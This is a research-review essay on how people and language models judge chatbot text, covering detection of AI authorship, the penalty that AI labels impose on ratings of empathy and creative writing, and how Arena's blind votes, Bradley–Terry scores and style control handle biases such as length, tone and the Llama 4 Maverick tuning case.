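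If people misjudge chatbots because they don't use the cues in the text, a hint about those cues should help. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, with 50 students who read excerpts from medical consultations. The patient was either a doctor playing the part or GPT-4o. Half of the students first read a short note saying that computers tend to be more formal, avoid "um" and "ah", repeat words less and sometimes give longer answers. Accuracy was 55% without the hint and 68% with it. Students without the hint called 68% of the GPT-4o patients human, so they leaned heavily towards that answer. The group averages imply that the hint raised d′, which measures how well students told the two apart regardless of such a lean, from about 0.3 to 1.1.

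A hint of a few sentences can evidently make a large difference. But "um" is an unusually easy clue because it appears in transcripts of speech and hardly ever in typed messages. The researchers had also derived the hint from consultations of the same kind. A hint about GPT-4's long answers would not have helped people identify GPT-5.

#### Meta-readout

Zhao and colleagues also compared the reasons judges gave with the features that predicted their choices. For people judging GPT-4's answers, the alignment between the two was 0.64 on one task and 0.62 on the other, so they had a fair but incomplete idea of how they were choosing. For GPT-5 as a judge, the alignment was only 0.30 on both tasks. GPT-5 often named the right features but got their direction wrong. For example, it wrote that greater detail had pointed to a machine, when it had actually treated detail as a sign of a person.

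Since each person judged only one pair, these figures compare the average explanation with the average choice and can't measure how well any individual knew their own reasons. They are still a reason for caution about the comments that evaluators collect alongside ratings, especially when the rater is a language model.

### Shared rules of thumb

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2023), by Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman, reports six experiments with 4,600 people. Participants read self-introductions of the kind people write on a dating site, to an employer or as a host renting out a room, and could not tell which ones a language model had written. They tended to take the word "I", contractions such as "can't", and mentions of family as signs of a human author, but these clues were misleading. The researchers then used the same clues to select machine-written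 texts that people judged to be human-written more often than texts by real people.

The persona that worked for GPT-4.5 may have exploited beliefs of the same kind. The Finnish judges believed that colloquial language was a sign of a person. In 23 cases a judge took it as proof of a human author, but only two of those verdicts were right, while 15 were wrong and six undecided. ChatGPT had instructions to write informally, and the human players often wrote standard Finnish. In earlier games where people tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to, language had been the most reliable clue, because human impostors get the slang wrong. A chatbot doesn't have that difficulty, so a rule the judges had learned from dealing with other people misled them.

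Because judges share such errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single judge. If each judge has a 27% chance of being right, as with GPT-4.5 using a persona, and they err independently, a majority vote of five will be right only about 13% of the time.

Taking a majority vote helps when people are usually right. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people to read 300 non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI had written each one. The majority vote of five readers who often used chatbots for writing was wrong about only one of them. These readers had received no special training or feedback, and they outperformed most of the automatic detectors in the study, even when the researchers had paraphrased the text or tried to make it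 sound more human. The readers looked for words that chatbots overuse and for qualities such as formality and lack of originality.

The individual readers need not have been as accurate as the group, which made one mistake in 300. Five people who are each right 90% of the time would be right about 99% of the time by majority vote if their errors were independent. But even 90% is far above any result in the tests with GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, and it seems to contradict Jones and Bergen, who found no consistent link between using chatbots and spotting them.

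Both results may be right. An article has hundreds of words in which a phrase that chatbots overuse can turn up, whereas the witnesses in San Diego wrote a few short messages. Jones and Bergen also asked how often people used chatbots for any purpose, and someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day sees less of its prose than someone who edits its drafts for work. Zhao and colleagues' results fall in between, since frequent users were better at identifying GPT-5's answer but no better at identifying the human one. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that 33 AI experts recognised machine-written responses more accurately than other judges.

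The right kind of practice therefore probably helps, at least with longer texts. But none of these studies randomly assigned people to practice, so the frequent users may already have been more attentive readers.

### Recognising the author and judging the answer

Raters can fail to spot a chatbot and still judge its answers well, as the invented panel did when it guessed the authors at chance but ranked Canberra first. The clues to authorship are mostly details such as punctuation and typing errors, which have little to do with whether an answer is right. Zhao and colleagues removed all the wrong answers before their experiment began, so their judges' poor results don't show whether the judges would have noticed a mistake.

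A chatbot that passes for a person is not necessarily a better chatbot. Without a persona, GPT-4o passed for human about as often as ELIZA did, although GPT-4o can explain a mortgage and ELIZA can't. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models' ability to imitate people was almost unrelated to their scores on standard measures of performance. Seeming human sometimes conflicts with being useful, because a chatbot that doesn't know an answer seems more human but doesn't help a user who wanted that answer. Bergen said, in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness".

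Evaluators therefore shouldn't use a detection test to choose their raters. The readers who recognised AI articles by their vocabulary showed that they know how chatbots write, but this doesn't show whether they could find a wrong dose in a medical answer. A pharmacist who has never used a chatbot would probably do that better.

The detection studies give evaluators some reason to worry. They show that people can overlook useful information and give weight to uninformative features, and that these habits can be common to most people. Judgements of quality could go wrong in the same way, for instance if raters take length as a sign of care, but showing this would require tests in which the evaluator knows which answers are correct.

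Hiding the source doesn't stop raters from guessing it. A rater may decide that an informal answer with a typo came from a person and a polished one from a machine, and be wrong about both. If beliefs about the source affect scores, these wrong guesses will too, and the evaluator won't know unless raters also report who they thought wrote each answer.

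## Does knowing that a machine wrote something change how good it seems?

Researchers can test how much a belief about the author matters by randomly assigning people to read a text with a true source label (information about who or what produced it), a false label or no label. Everyone reads the same text, so if the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the label caused the difference.

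Many of these experiments use texts by both people and machines, and label each kind sometimes as human-written and sometimes as machine-written. Researchers can then test whether the machine's text is better separately from whether people mark it down because they are told a machine wrote it, which they couldn't do if every label were true.

### The human-authorship halo

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one dull story 99 times, each in a different style, such as a sonnet, a dream or Cockney slang. In the story, a man argues with another passenger on a bus and later gets advice about his clothes from a friend. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 of the versions from an English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They gave GPT-4 only a plain telling of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science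 fiction.

Each of 556 people saw five pairs of passages and chose the one in each pair that better matched the named style. The blind condition labeled the passages A and B, and nothing in the task mentioned AI. The open-label condition showed the true authors. The counterfactual condition swapped the labels, so GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name. Thirteen language models then did the same task. In a second study, 14 models judged passages written by all 14. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage.

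| Evaluators | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 AI models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

People slightly preferred GPT-4's passages when they weren't told who or what had written them. True labels reduced that preference by 7.5 points, enough to remove it, while swapped labels increased it. Haverals and Martin define the bias as the 13.7-point difference between the true-label and swapped-label conditions, so their figure is larger than the effect of true labels alone.

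The labels were also unequal, since one named Queneau, a celebrated author, and his translator, while the other read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". Haverals and Martin later tested language models with plainer labels ("AI-authored" and "Human-authored") and credited one passage to an award-winning AI. The models' bias hardly changed, but people weren't given these tests, so some of their 13.7-point bias may reflect respect for Queneau. People also decided faster when they saw labels, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, which is consistent with using the label as a shortcut.

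All 13 models in the first study favoured passages labelled as human-written, and each did so more strongly than people did. In the second study, swapping the labels on two passages changed a model's choice between them about a third of the time. The models' reasons changed too. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented words in Queneau's science fiction when the labels were correct, but dismissed them as excessive when the labels were swapped. The models wrote their reasons after choosing, so we can't tell from them how the models chose. Haverals and Martin suggest that models pick up the bias from their training text and from training on human preferences, but they did not test this.

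One exercise required a passage without the letter "e", a rule anyone could check. Queneau's translator followed it, but GPT-4 used the letter nine times. The AI models chose GPT-4's failed attempt 29% of the time under true labels and 64% when the labels were swapped to present it as human writing. Among people, the share choosing it fell from 39% to 18%. With only about 30 people in each group, that fall could be chance, but there is no sign that the human label made them more forgiving.

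Larger experiments confirm that an AI label lowers ratings of creative writing. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with 27,491 people, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis's *Selling Advice* (2026). The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports an average drop of 6.2%, which would lower a rating of 5.0 to about 4.7.

An AI label may lower people's ratings of a text without making them enjoy it less. In an experiment that Abel describes, 654 people assessed a short story and could pay or work to finish reading it. They rated the story lower when it was labeled as AI-written, but they spent as long reading it and offered as much money or work to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. The lower ratings may partly reflect people's opinions of AI in general.

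### Emotional support

Who wrote a text might matter more when the text is supposed to show that somebody cares. In *AI can help people feel heard*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) asked people to describe a complex situation in their lives. Each person got a reply from either another person or Bing Chat, Microsoft's chatbot, and was told, sometimes falsely, whether a human or an AI had written it. Bing Chat's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but people felt more heard when the reply was labeled as human than when it was labeled as AI.

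Ovsyannikova and colleagues (2025) note in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people felt equally heard by the chatbot and by humans when both were labeled truthfully. The label must therefore have lowered the chatbot's rating by about as much as its lead over humans.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people in which a language model wrote every reply and only the label varied. In the first study, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and then waited a minute while, they believed, either an AI or another participant wrote a reply. Those who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic. Across the studies, the difference came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing the person's feelings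 and caring about them.

Suspecting that AI had helped write a reply seemed to affect ratings much as a label did. Among people told that the reply came from another person, those who suspected AI help rated it lower. This is weaker evidence than the labels provide, because a stilted reply could have caused both the suspicion and the low rating. Still, we would expect this pattern if raters' private guesses about the author affect their scores.

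One close replication found the same main result. Dora Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4 and analysed answers from 272 people. The label had an effect of 0.47 standard deviations, in the same direction as in the original study. Replies averaged 9.2 out of 10 for empathy when labelled as human and 8.5 when labelled as AI, so people still found replies very empathic when they knew a machine had written them. The link with suspicion was also in the same direction as in the original study, but it was not significant.

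A looser replication, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), found less of an effect. It used 100 pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4, all chosen because earlier readers had thought they sounded especially human. In the first experiment, 641 people rated five pieces each. The table shows how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that they would be satisfied with the advice.

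| Who wrote the advice | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

Festor and colleagues report no significant effect of the label here, but they had set a strict threshold (p < 0.01). Their result (p = 0.038) would be significant at the usual 0.05. The difference between the human and AI labels is roughly 0.15 standard deviations.

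They also had to drop 288 people who misremembered what they had been told about the author in the instructions. This left 268 people in the AI group but only 155 in the group without a label. If the groups started out about equal, half of the no-label group was dropped, and those who remained may not be typical.

The second experiment repeated the label on every page, beside an icon of a person or a robot. Among 500 people, the AI label now lowered ratings of overall quality by 0.26 standard deviations and ratings of emotional empathy (whether the author seemed to share the friend's feelings) by 0.21. Its effects on whether the author seemed to understand the friend or want to help did not meet the strict threshold.

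### How general the penalty is

Medical advice shows a similar pattern. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) gave about 1,050 people advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI or both. The AI label made the advice seem less empathic (by 0.27 standard deviations) and less reliable (by 0.28), but no harder to understand. Crediting a human alongside the AI did not improve the ratings.

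Political messages are an exception. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies. The messages moved their views by almost ten percentage points on average, whether they were labeled as written by AI or by a human expert, and most readers believed the label. This suggests that judging a text is different from being persuaded by it.

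*Descriptive Statistics*, the output of a meta-analysis, has the widest collection of results, covering 440 effects from 72 articles. On average, an AI label lowered people's responses by 0.21 standard deviations, with a larger drop for feelings (0.31) than for thoughts and beliefs (0.11). The effects varied so much that a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from a drop of 1.20 to a rise of 0.78.

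The penalty was 0.27 when the comparison was with a human expert and about zero when it was with an ordinary person, which is another reason to suspect that Queneau's name may have affected the ratings. The penalty has also shrunk, to 0.12 in studies from 2020 onwards. But the most recent articles are from 2023, and they cover robots and forecasting algorithms as well as chatbots, so they are limited evidence of how people treat chatbots now.

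### Gains from the text and losses from the label

An AI label usually makes a machine seem worse, whereas the usual worry about human-like cues is that they make it seem better than it is. A chatbot's reply can be subject to both effects. In Festor and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4's advice scored 0.49 points higher than people's when both were labeled as human. Labeling GPT-4's advice as AI lowered its score by 0.22 points, so its lead was 0.27 points when both were labeled truthfully.

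An evaluator who saw only the last figure would underestimate how much readers liked the words. Correcting for only one effect can also make a score less accurate. Suppose a warm manner adds 0.5 points to a chatbot's score and the AI label subtracts 0.5. The two effects cancel, so the score is accurate. If the evaluator then removes the warm phrases but keeps the label, the score will be half a point too low.

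It is harder to say how much of the gain comes from manner, because GPT-4's advice also differed from people's in content. Readers very consistently prefer AI replies. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, cite a review in which all 19 measured effects favoured the AI, by 0.54 standard deviations on average. They looked for an explanation in the replies themselves, using 101 Reddit posts asking for support.

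About nine in ten replies from three language models restated the person's situation and told them that their feelings made sense, then moved on to advice and information. Human writers followed that sequence in 61% of their replies. 17% of the human writers told a story about themselves, which the models never did.

This formula may be why people like the replies, but the study did not test this by varying only the formula. Raters who see only a few replies also have little chance to notice the repetition. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening will see the same opening many times and may come to like it less.

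In *Applying social cognition to feedback chatbots* (2025), Brummernhenrich, Paulus and Jucks had 284 students read a dialogue in which a speaker labelled as a chatbot or a teacher gave either polite or direct feedback. The speaker seemed more benevolent when polite, and less benevolent when labelled as a chatbot.

Human-like features might also reduce the penalty. In the meta-analysis, the penalty was 0.07 for human-like systems and 0.23 for others, but only 49 of the effects involved human-like systems and the difference was not significant.

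### When the author is part of the value

People have reasons to care who wrote a message of emotional support, so the penalty for AI authorship may not be a bias. *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026) argues that people can judge from human empathy how close a relationship is and whether the other person will stand by them later. A friend who gives up an evening to listen will probably do so again. Perry (2026), in *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, adds that people value the effort, and reports experiments in which the effort they perceived strongly predicted how much empathy and trust they felt. If this is right, the label gives readers information they can't get from the words alone.

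In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants called a chatbot's empathy a simulation, and most thought it lacked shared feeling and caring. The label also affected these aspects most in Rubin and colleagues' studies.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) had participants repeatedly choose whether a human or an AI would respond to a distressing situation, and always told them the truth about the source. Participants chose humans more often, but gave the AI's replies higher ratings when they did choose them. The AI's ratings may be inflated because they come only from occasions when participants wanted an AI reply. Even so, a high rating for an AI's reply evidently doesn't mean that people would rather get their replies from an AI.

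The same objection applies to art. PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works* describes a study in which viewers who believed AI had made a painting of tsunami survivors felt less awe and, as a result, less empathy. A viewer may reasonably care whether an artist chose to remember those people.

The objection doesn't justify every effect of a label. Haverals and Martin asked which passage matched a style, such as avoiding the letter "e", and the author's name has no bearing on whether a passage does that. Hiding the source corrects such ratings. It also helps when a pharmacist checks a dose, since the correct dose can be looked up.

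When a patient can't check advice for themselves, its source is a clue to how reliable it is. Rating it lower because it came from an AI is then a mistake only if the patient misjudges how often AI advice is wrong.

If an evaluator wants to know how a reply will affect the people who receive it, hiding its source from raters changes what the ratings measure. Users of a support chatbot normally know that it is a chatbot, but raters who see no label may assume that a person wrote the reply. Festor and colleagues' readers perhaps did, since their scores were almost the same with no label as with a human label. Ratings made on that assumption would predict how comforting the reply would be if it came from a person.

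Thornton (2026), in *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, compares AI empathy to a placebo and argues that even a clear benefit might not justify using it. Whether or not that is right, a service that discloses it is a machine can't offer comfort that depends on users believing it is a person. Evaluators therefore have to tell raters that a machine wrote the text if they want to measure how much comfort such a service can offer.

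## What does a blind comparison of two chatbots leave uncorrected?

The best-known blind comparison of chatbots is Arena, a public website that ranks them by visitors' votes. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena. By Arena's own count, it has more than 10 million monthly users, who have cast over 82 million votes. AI companies cite its rankings when they announce new models, so they have a reason to build models that voters like.

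### One prompt, two answers, one vote

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) calls the comparisons "anonymous, randomized battles". A visitor writes a prompt, and the site sends it to two randomly chosen models and shows their answers as A and B. The visitor votes for one answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The site reveals the models' names after the vote (Arena, *How It Works*). Votes cast with the names showing don't count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*).

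A blind comparison keeps brand loyalty out of the vote. Voters know that both answers come from machines, so any penalty for AI authorship should apply equally to both. Neither chatbot asks for its own rating, so politeness shouldn't help one more than the other. Both answer the same prompt, so neither gets an easier question.

But voters still see everything in the text itself, from its length and headings to any praise for the question.

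### From votes to scores

A model's share of wins would be a poor score, because some models happen to meet stronger opponents. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns many pairwise choices into one strength score for each competitor:

P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB)

P(A beats B) is the probability that a voter prefers model A's answer, and βA and βB are the two models' strengths. The function σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two equally strong models each win half the time, since σ(0) is 0.5. If A's strength is 0.4 higher than B's, A wins about 60% of the time.

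Arena's software uses logistic regression, a standard procedure, to find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between strengths affect that probability, so adding 10 to every model's strength would not change it. Arena therefore needs a fixed point, and LMArena (2025) describes holding an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at a score of 1114 and measuring the others against it.

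This formula doesn't include the reason for a vote. If voters like long answers, a wordy model will get a higher β, just as a more accurate model would. Collecting more votes makes the estimate of β more precise but doesn't remove the effect of length.

### Adding style to the formula

The research group LMSYS, which ran the site in its early years, tried to separate the two in 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* adds a term to the formula:

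P(A beats B) = σ(βA − βB + γ·z)

Here z lists the differences in style between the two answers, with one number for each feature, such as length. γ lists a weight for each feature, and γ·z is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. In this method, which Arena calls style control, the regression estimates the strengths β and the weights γ together. Each β then describes how a model would do against opponents whose answers had the same measured style as its own.

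The regression can separate length from strength because each model's answers vary in length. If A beats B more often when A's answer is unusually long, the regression attributes some of A's wins to length. It then removes that effect from the scores of models that usually write more than their opponents.

The weights are easy to misread because z isn't a count of words. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

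(feature of A − feature of B) ÷ (feature of A + feature of B)

An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives 20 ÷ 1,020, or about 0.02. The same 20-token gap between answers of 40 and 20 tokens gives 20 ÷ 60, or about 0.33. LMSYS then normalises these numbers so that the weights for different features can be compared. Normalising usually means dividing by the standard deviation, which makes one unit roughly a typical difference between two answers. If the standard deviation were 0.3, a 325-token answer would be one unit longer than a 175-token answer.

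### Length and warmth

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji and tone to the features. They used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to sort the chatbots' side of each conversation into one of five tones, from "very negative" (such as angry or sarcastic) to "very positive" (such as very cheerful or highly encouraging). The last column of the table converts each weight into a chatbot's chance of winning an otherwise even match if it has one more unit of that feature.

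| Feature | Weight (γ) | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Very positive tone | 0.0285 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Positive tone | 0.0146 | 50.4% |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Very negative tone | −0.0034 | 49.9% |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | 49.9% |
| Neutral tone | −0.0258 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | −0.0428 | 48.9% |

Length mattered far more than positive tone. One unit of extra length raised a chatbot's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while one unit of very positive tone raised it to about 51%. In chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, these effects equal about 41 and 5 points. Emoji made practically no difference.

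The comparison may slightly understate the effect of tone, though. An answer either has a very positive tone or doesn't, so there is no typical amount of it. If Chen and colleagues scaled tone in the same way as length, a complete change of tone counts as more than one unit. For example, if 10% of answers were very positive and 50% were neutral, a very positive answer would beat an otherwise equal neutral one about 53% of the time. That is still less than the effect of one unit of length, but more than the table suggests. A rare tone can also matter a good deal in the few battles where it appears.

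In Chen and colleagues' uncorrected results, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Most of that advantage probably comes from differences other than tone, such as the length of cheerful answers or the quality of the models that write them. Surprisingly, very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. The researchers suspect that users had asked for them, with prompts such as "Roast me".

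The correction changed some models' rankings considerably. In the 2024 analysis, which corrected only for length and formatting, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed in first place. In 2025, when the correction also covered tone and emoji, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7 rose.

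### Arena's practice in 2026

Arena now publishes its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The version with style control seems to be the usual default. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the version without style control the default for search in August 2025 because style had different effects there.

Chen and colleagues planned to add tone to every category, but probably did not. The style-control data that LMArena released three months later contained counts of tokens and formatting but no measure of tone. Anyone can add one, because LMArena has released its ranking code, which accepts extra features.

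Arena has since extended the same method to other biases. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-to-one chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to the formula.

A preference for the left-hand answer is less harmful than a preference for longer answers. If the site places models at random, each one benefits from the left-hand position about equally often. Random placement doesn't even out the preference for length, because some models write long answers almost every time.

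Arena no longer relies only on votes. Agent Arena, a ranking it launched in June 2026 for models that carry out longer tasks, also uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files or have to ask again.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model built for Arena's voters is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025. An "experimental chat version" took second place on the leaderboard, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). It fell to fifth with style control switched on.

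After users raised questions, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles. In them, it wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies. Arena then tested the version of Maverick that Meta had released publicly, which ranked 32nd.

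Hiding the models' names didn't help here, because Meta had changed the answers themselves. Controlling for style lowered the experimental version by only three places, while the public version ranked 30 places lower. These figures exaggerate the difference in quality, since many models had nearly equal scores and a small change could move one past several others. Even so, style control left most of the gap unexplained.

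Meta's tuning may also have improved the content of the answers, or it may instead have added things that voters liked and nobody had counted, such as jokes or more conversational explanations. The emoticons themselves probably had little effect, judging by the weight for emoji. A reader who saw only the experimental version's fifth place could not have known that people were unable to download that model.

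Developers can also gain from testing several versions. Arena lets them test unreleased models under codenames, and a model they then release can enter the public ranking. If a company tests ten equally good versions and chance typically moves each score by 5 points, the highest score will on average be about 8 points too high. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the scores of models tested this way as "preliminary" until they collect enough votes after release.

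LMArena and its critics disagree about how much large companies benefit from their access to the site. The paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* puts the share of open models on the leaderboard at 8.8%. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* gives 40.9% and argues that the paper left out models such as Llama.

### What the weights can't separate

A weight for style is a correlation, as both LMSYS and Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the correction can be too large or too small.

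Style control corrects too much when a style feature comes with real quality. For someone who asks how to solve an equation, a worked explanation is longer than a bare answer but also more useful. Suppose a model's answers are typically one unit longer than its rivals' and it wins 56% of its battles. Style control will rate it level with them whether the extra words are padding or explanation, but that is right only if they are padding. Refusals cause a similar problem. They tend to be short, and users who wanted an answer will usually vote against them, so some of the apparent preference for length may be a preference for getting an answer at all.

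The effect of tone on votes is also hard to separate from the effect of correctness. In a sample exchange published with *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, a user asks how many sisters Sally has if she has three brothers and each brother has two sisters. The chatbot scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then answers seven. The correct answer is one. Chen and colleagues use this reply to illustrate a negative tone, but a voter who rejected it might have been objecting to the wrong answer.

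The correction is too small when voters respond to a feature that nobody measured. LMSYS's own figures show how much the weights depend on which features the formula includes.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

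Lists seem to matter more than three times as much when length is left out of the formula, because long answers tend to contain more lists. In Chen and colleagues' results, the weight for a very positive tone similarly rose from 0.0285 to 0.0419 when they left out length and formatting. That weight could just as well fall if someone added a measure of humour or factual accuracy.

The method also can't isolate the effect of a habit that never varies. If one chatbot began every answer with the same compliment and no other chatbot did, there would be no battles comparing that chatbot with and without the compliment, so its effect would count as part of the chatbot's strength.

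LMSYS wrote in 2024 that it hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting, which could show whether voters prefer a longer version of an answer even when it adds no information. Until then, the two rankings are best read together. A model that does well on both probably doesn't rank highly because of length or formatting. If a model does well on only one, a reader has to look at its answers to find out why.

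### Recognising a model by its manner

Some users try to get round the anonymity by asking a chatbot its name. Arena uses a language model to find such prompts and removes the associated votes, which made up less than 4% of the total in July 2025. But voters may be able to identify a chatbot without asking.

*Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) analysed 241,768 Arena battles from 2024 and 2025 and found clear differences in how companies' models write. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in roughly 30% to 40% of their answers, compared with 24% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. Google's and xAI's models wrote the longest answers. Arena reveals the models' names after every vote, so regular visitors can check their guesses about which model wrote which answer.

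The evidence so far is indirect, and doesn't show that voters recognise models or that they vote differently when they do. Arena could measure recognition by asking voters to guess the models' names before it reveals them.

Some of the bias that a blind comparison leaves uncorrected comes from longer conversations. On LMArena, a user who has voted can ask a follow-up question, which goes to two new models along with the winning answer from the previous round. LMArena found that Gemini models did worse in these later rounds than in first rounds, but the drop was smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model. A user who has just voted for a Gemini answer may like that style or recognise it. A Gemini model may also continue a conversation more easily when another Gemini model began it. The same test on OpenAI's models gave mixed results.

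The bias that Arena corrected in May 2026 is similar, but recognition is a more plausible explanation for it. The users in those battles had been chatting with a model they knew by name, and many had presumably chosen it because they liked it. When two anonymous answers then appeared, one from the same company could have looked familiar. Arena's extra term removes the average advantage of same-company answers, whatever its cause, but only in battles that begin from a chat with a named model. It doesn't correct for voters who recognise a favourite model in an ordinary battle.

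### Tone, hesitation and the type of question

Style control gives each feature a single weight for all prompts. Caoui let the weights vary with the prompt, treating each vote as a consumer's choice between two products. Caoui also measured how easy each answer was to read and used a language model to label its tone as positive, neutral or negative, and separately as assertive ("You should do X"), neutral or tentative ("This might help").

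On average, voters preferred positive answers to neutral ones and strongly disliked negative and tentative ones. The preference for positive answers agrees with Chen and colleagues' findings. It is also compatible with the finding that people chose answers that sounded slightly less human-like, since "Excellent question!" is cheerful whether or not it sounds like something a person would say. The dislike of tentative answers is harder to interpret because "I don't know" counted as tentative, so some voters may have objected to getting no answer rather than to a cautious manner.

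Other preferences depended on the task. Voters liked complex language in answers about mathematics and code, but mostly disliked it in practical advice. Tables, lists and bold text helped an answer most when people wanted information or advice. A correction that gives lists the same weight in every comparison will therefore be too small in some and too large in others.

Caoui also estimated how much more value users got from the chatbots available in July 2025 than from those available a year earlier. Better capabilities accounted for 61% of the gain for the average user and 71% of the gain in coding. In practical advice, 44% to 47% of the gain came from things like tone, readability and formatting. Style control would remove some of these from a model's score, whereas Caoui counts them as benefits to the user. Both treatments can be reasonable, since someone choosing a chatbot to explain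 a tenancy agreement may want readability to count, while someone comparing how much two models know about tenancy law may not. Caoui's estimates are also correlations, and the paper is a preliminary draft.

Blind comparison also doesn't correct for who votes. Arena attracts many researchers, engineers and other technical people, and 21% of the English prompts in Caoui's data were about mathematics or code. Among ChatGPT users, the share had fallen to 5.1% by 2025. Caoui reweights the prompts to resemble those of ChatGPT users, but that can't correct the results if engineers like a different kind of answer to the same question than other users do.

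### Individual rankings

An average can also hide disagreement between voters. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (*Personalized Benchmarking*, 2026) used Arena votes to rank 20 models separately for each of 115 users, then compared each user's ranking with the overall one. The average correlation was 0.04, or almost no relationship, when they used the Bradley–Terry model, and 0.43 when they used Elo, a method from chess that adjusts two competitors' ratings after each match.

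Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. They argue that the Bradley–Terry model captures individual tastes that Elo smooths away. But both methods used the same votes, and having too few votes could also explain the difference.

The users had cast at least 25 votes each and asked an average of 59 different questions. In 59 battles, a user would see each of the 20 models about six times. A model that truly wins 60% of its battles will, by chance, win three or fewer of six about 46% of the time. Even people with identical tastes would therefore get quite different rankings. Bradley–Terry ratings are especially sensitive to chance, because they can be extreme for a model that happened to win its only two or three battles. Elo ratings stay close to their starting point after so few battles, which may be why they agreed better with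 the overall ranking.

Researchers could check for this by splitting each user's votes in half and ranking the models from each half. If the two rankings resembled each other more than they resembled the overall one, the user would have a distinct taste. Rankings that matched neither each other nor the overall one would point to noise.

Gârbacea and colleagues predicted each user's model scores from the topics and writing style of that user's questions. Compared with giving everyone the average scores, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry. That suggests some real differences between users, but the researchers tested the predictions on only 18 people and chose the design of their prediction model by how well it did on the same 18. The improvement would probably be smaller with new users.

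The votes are also old, from a set that LMSYS (2023) collected between April and June 2023, when the models on the site ranged from GPT-4 to small academic projects. People with different tastes could still have agreed that GPT-4 was better than most of the others. Taste may decide more of the votes between two leading models of 2026, but measuring taste would also take many more votes from each person.

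## Do raters mistake a pleasing or confident manner for a correct answer?

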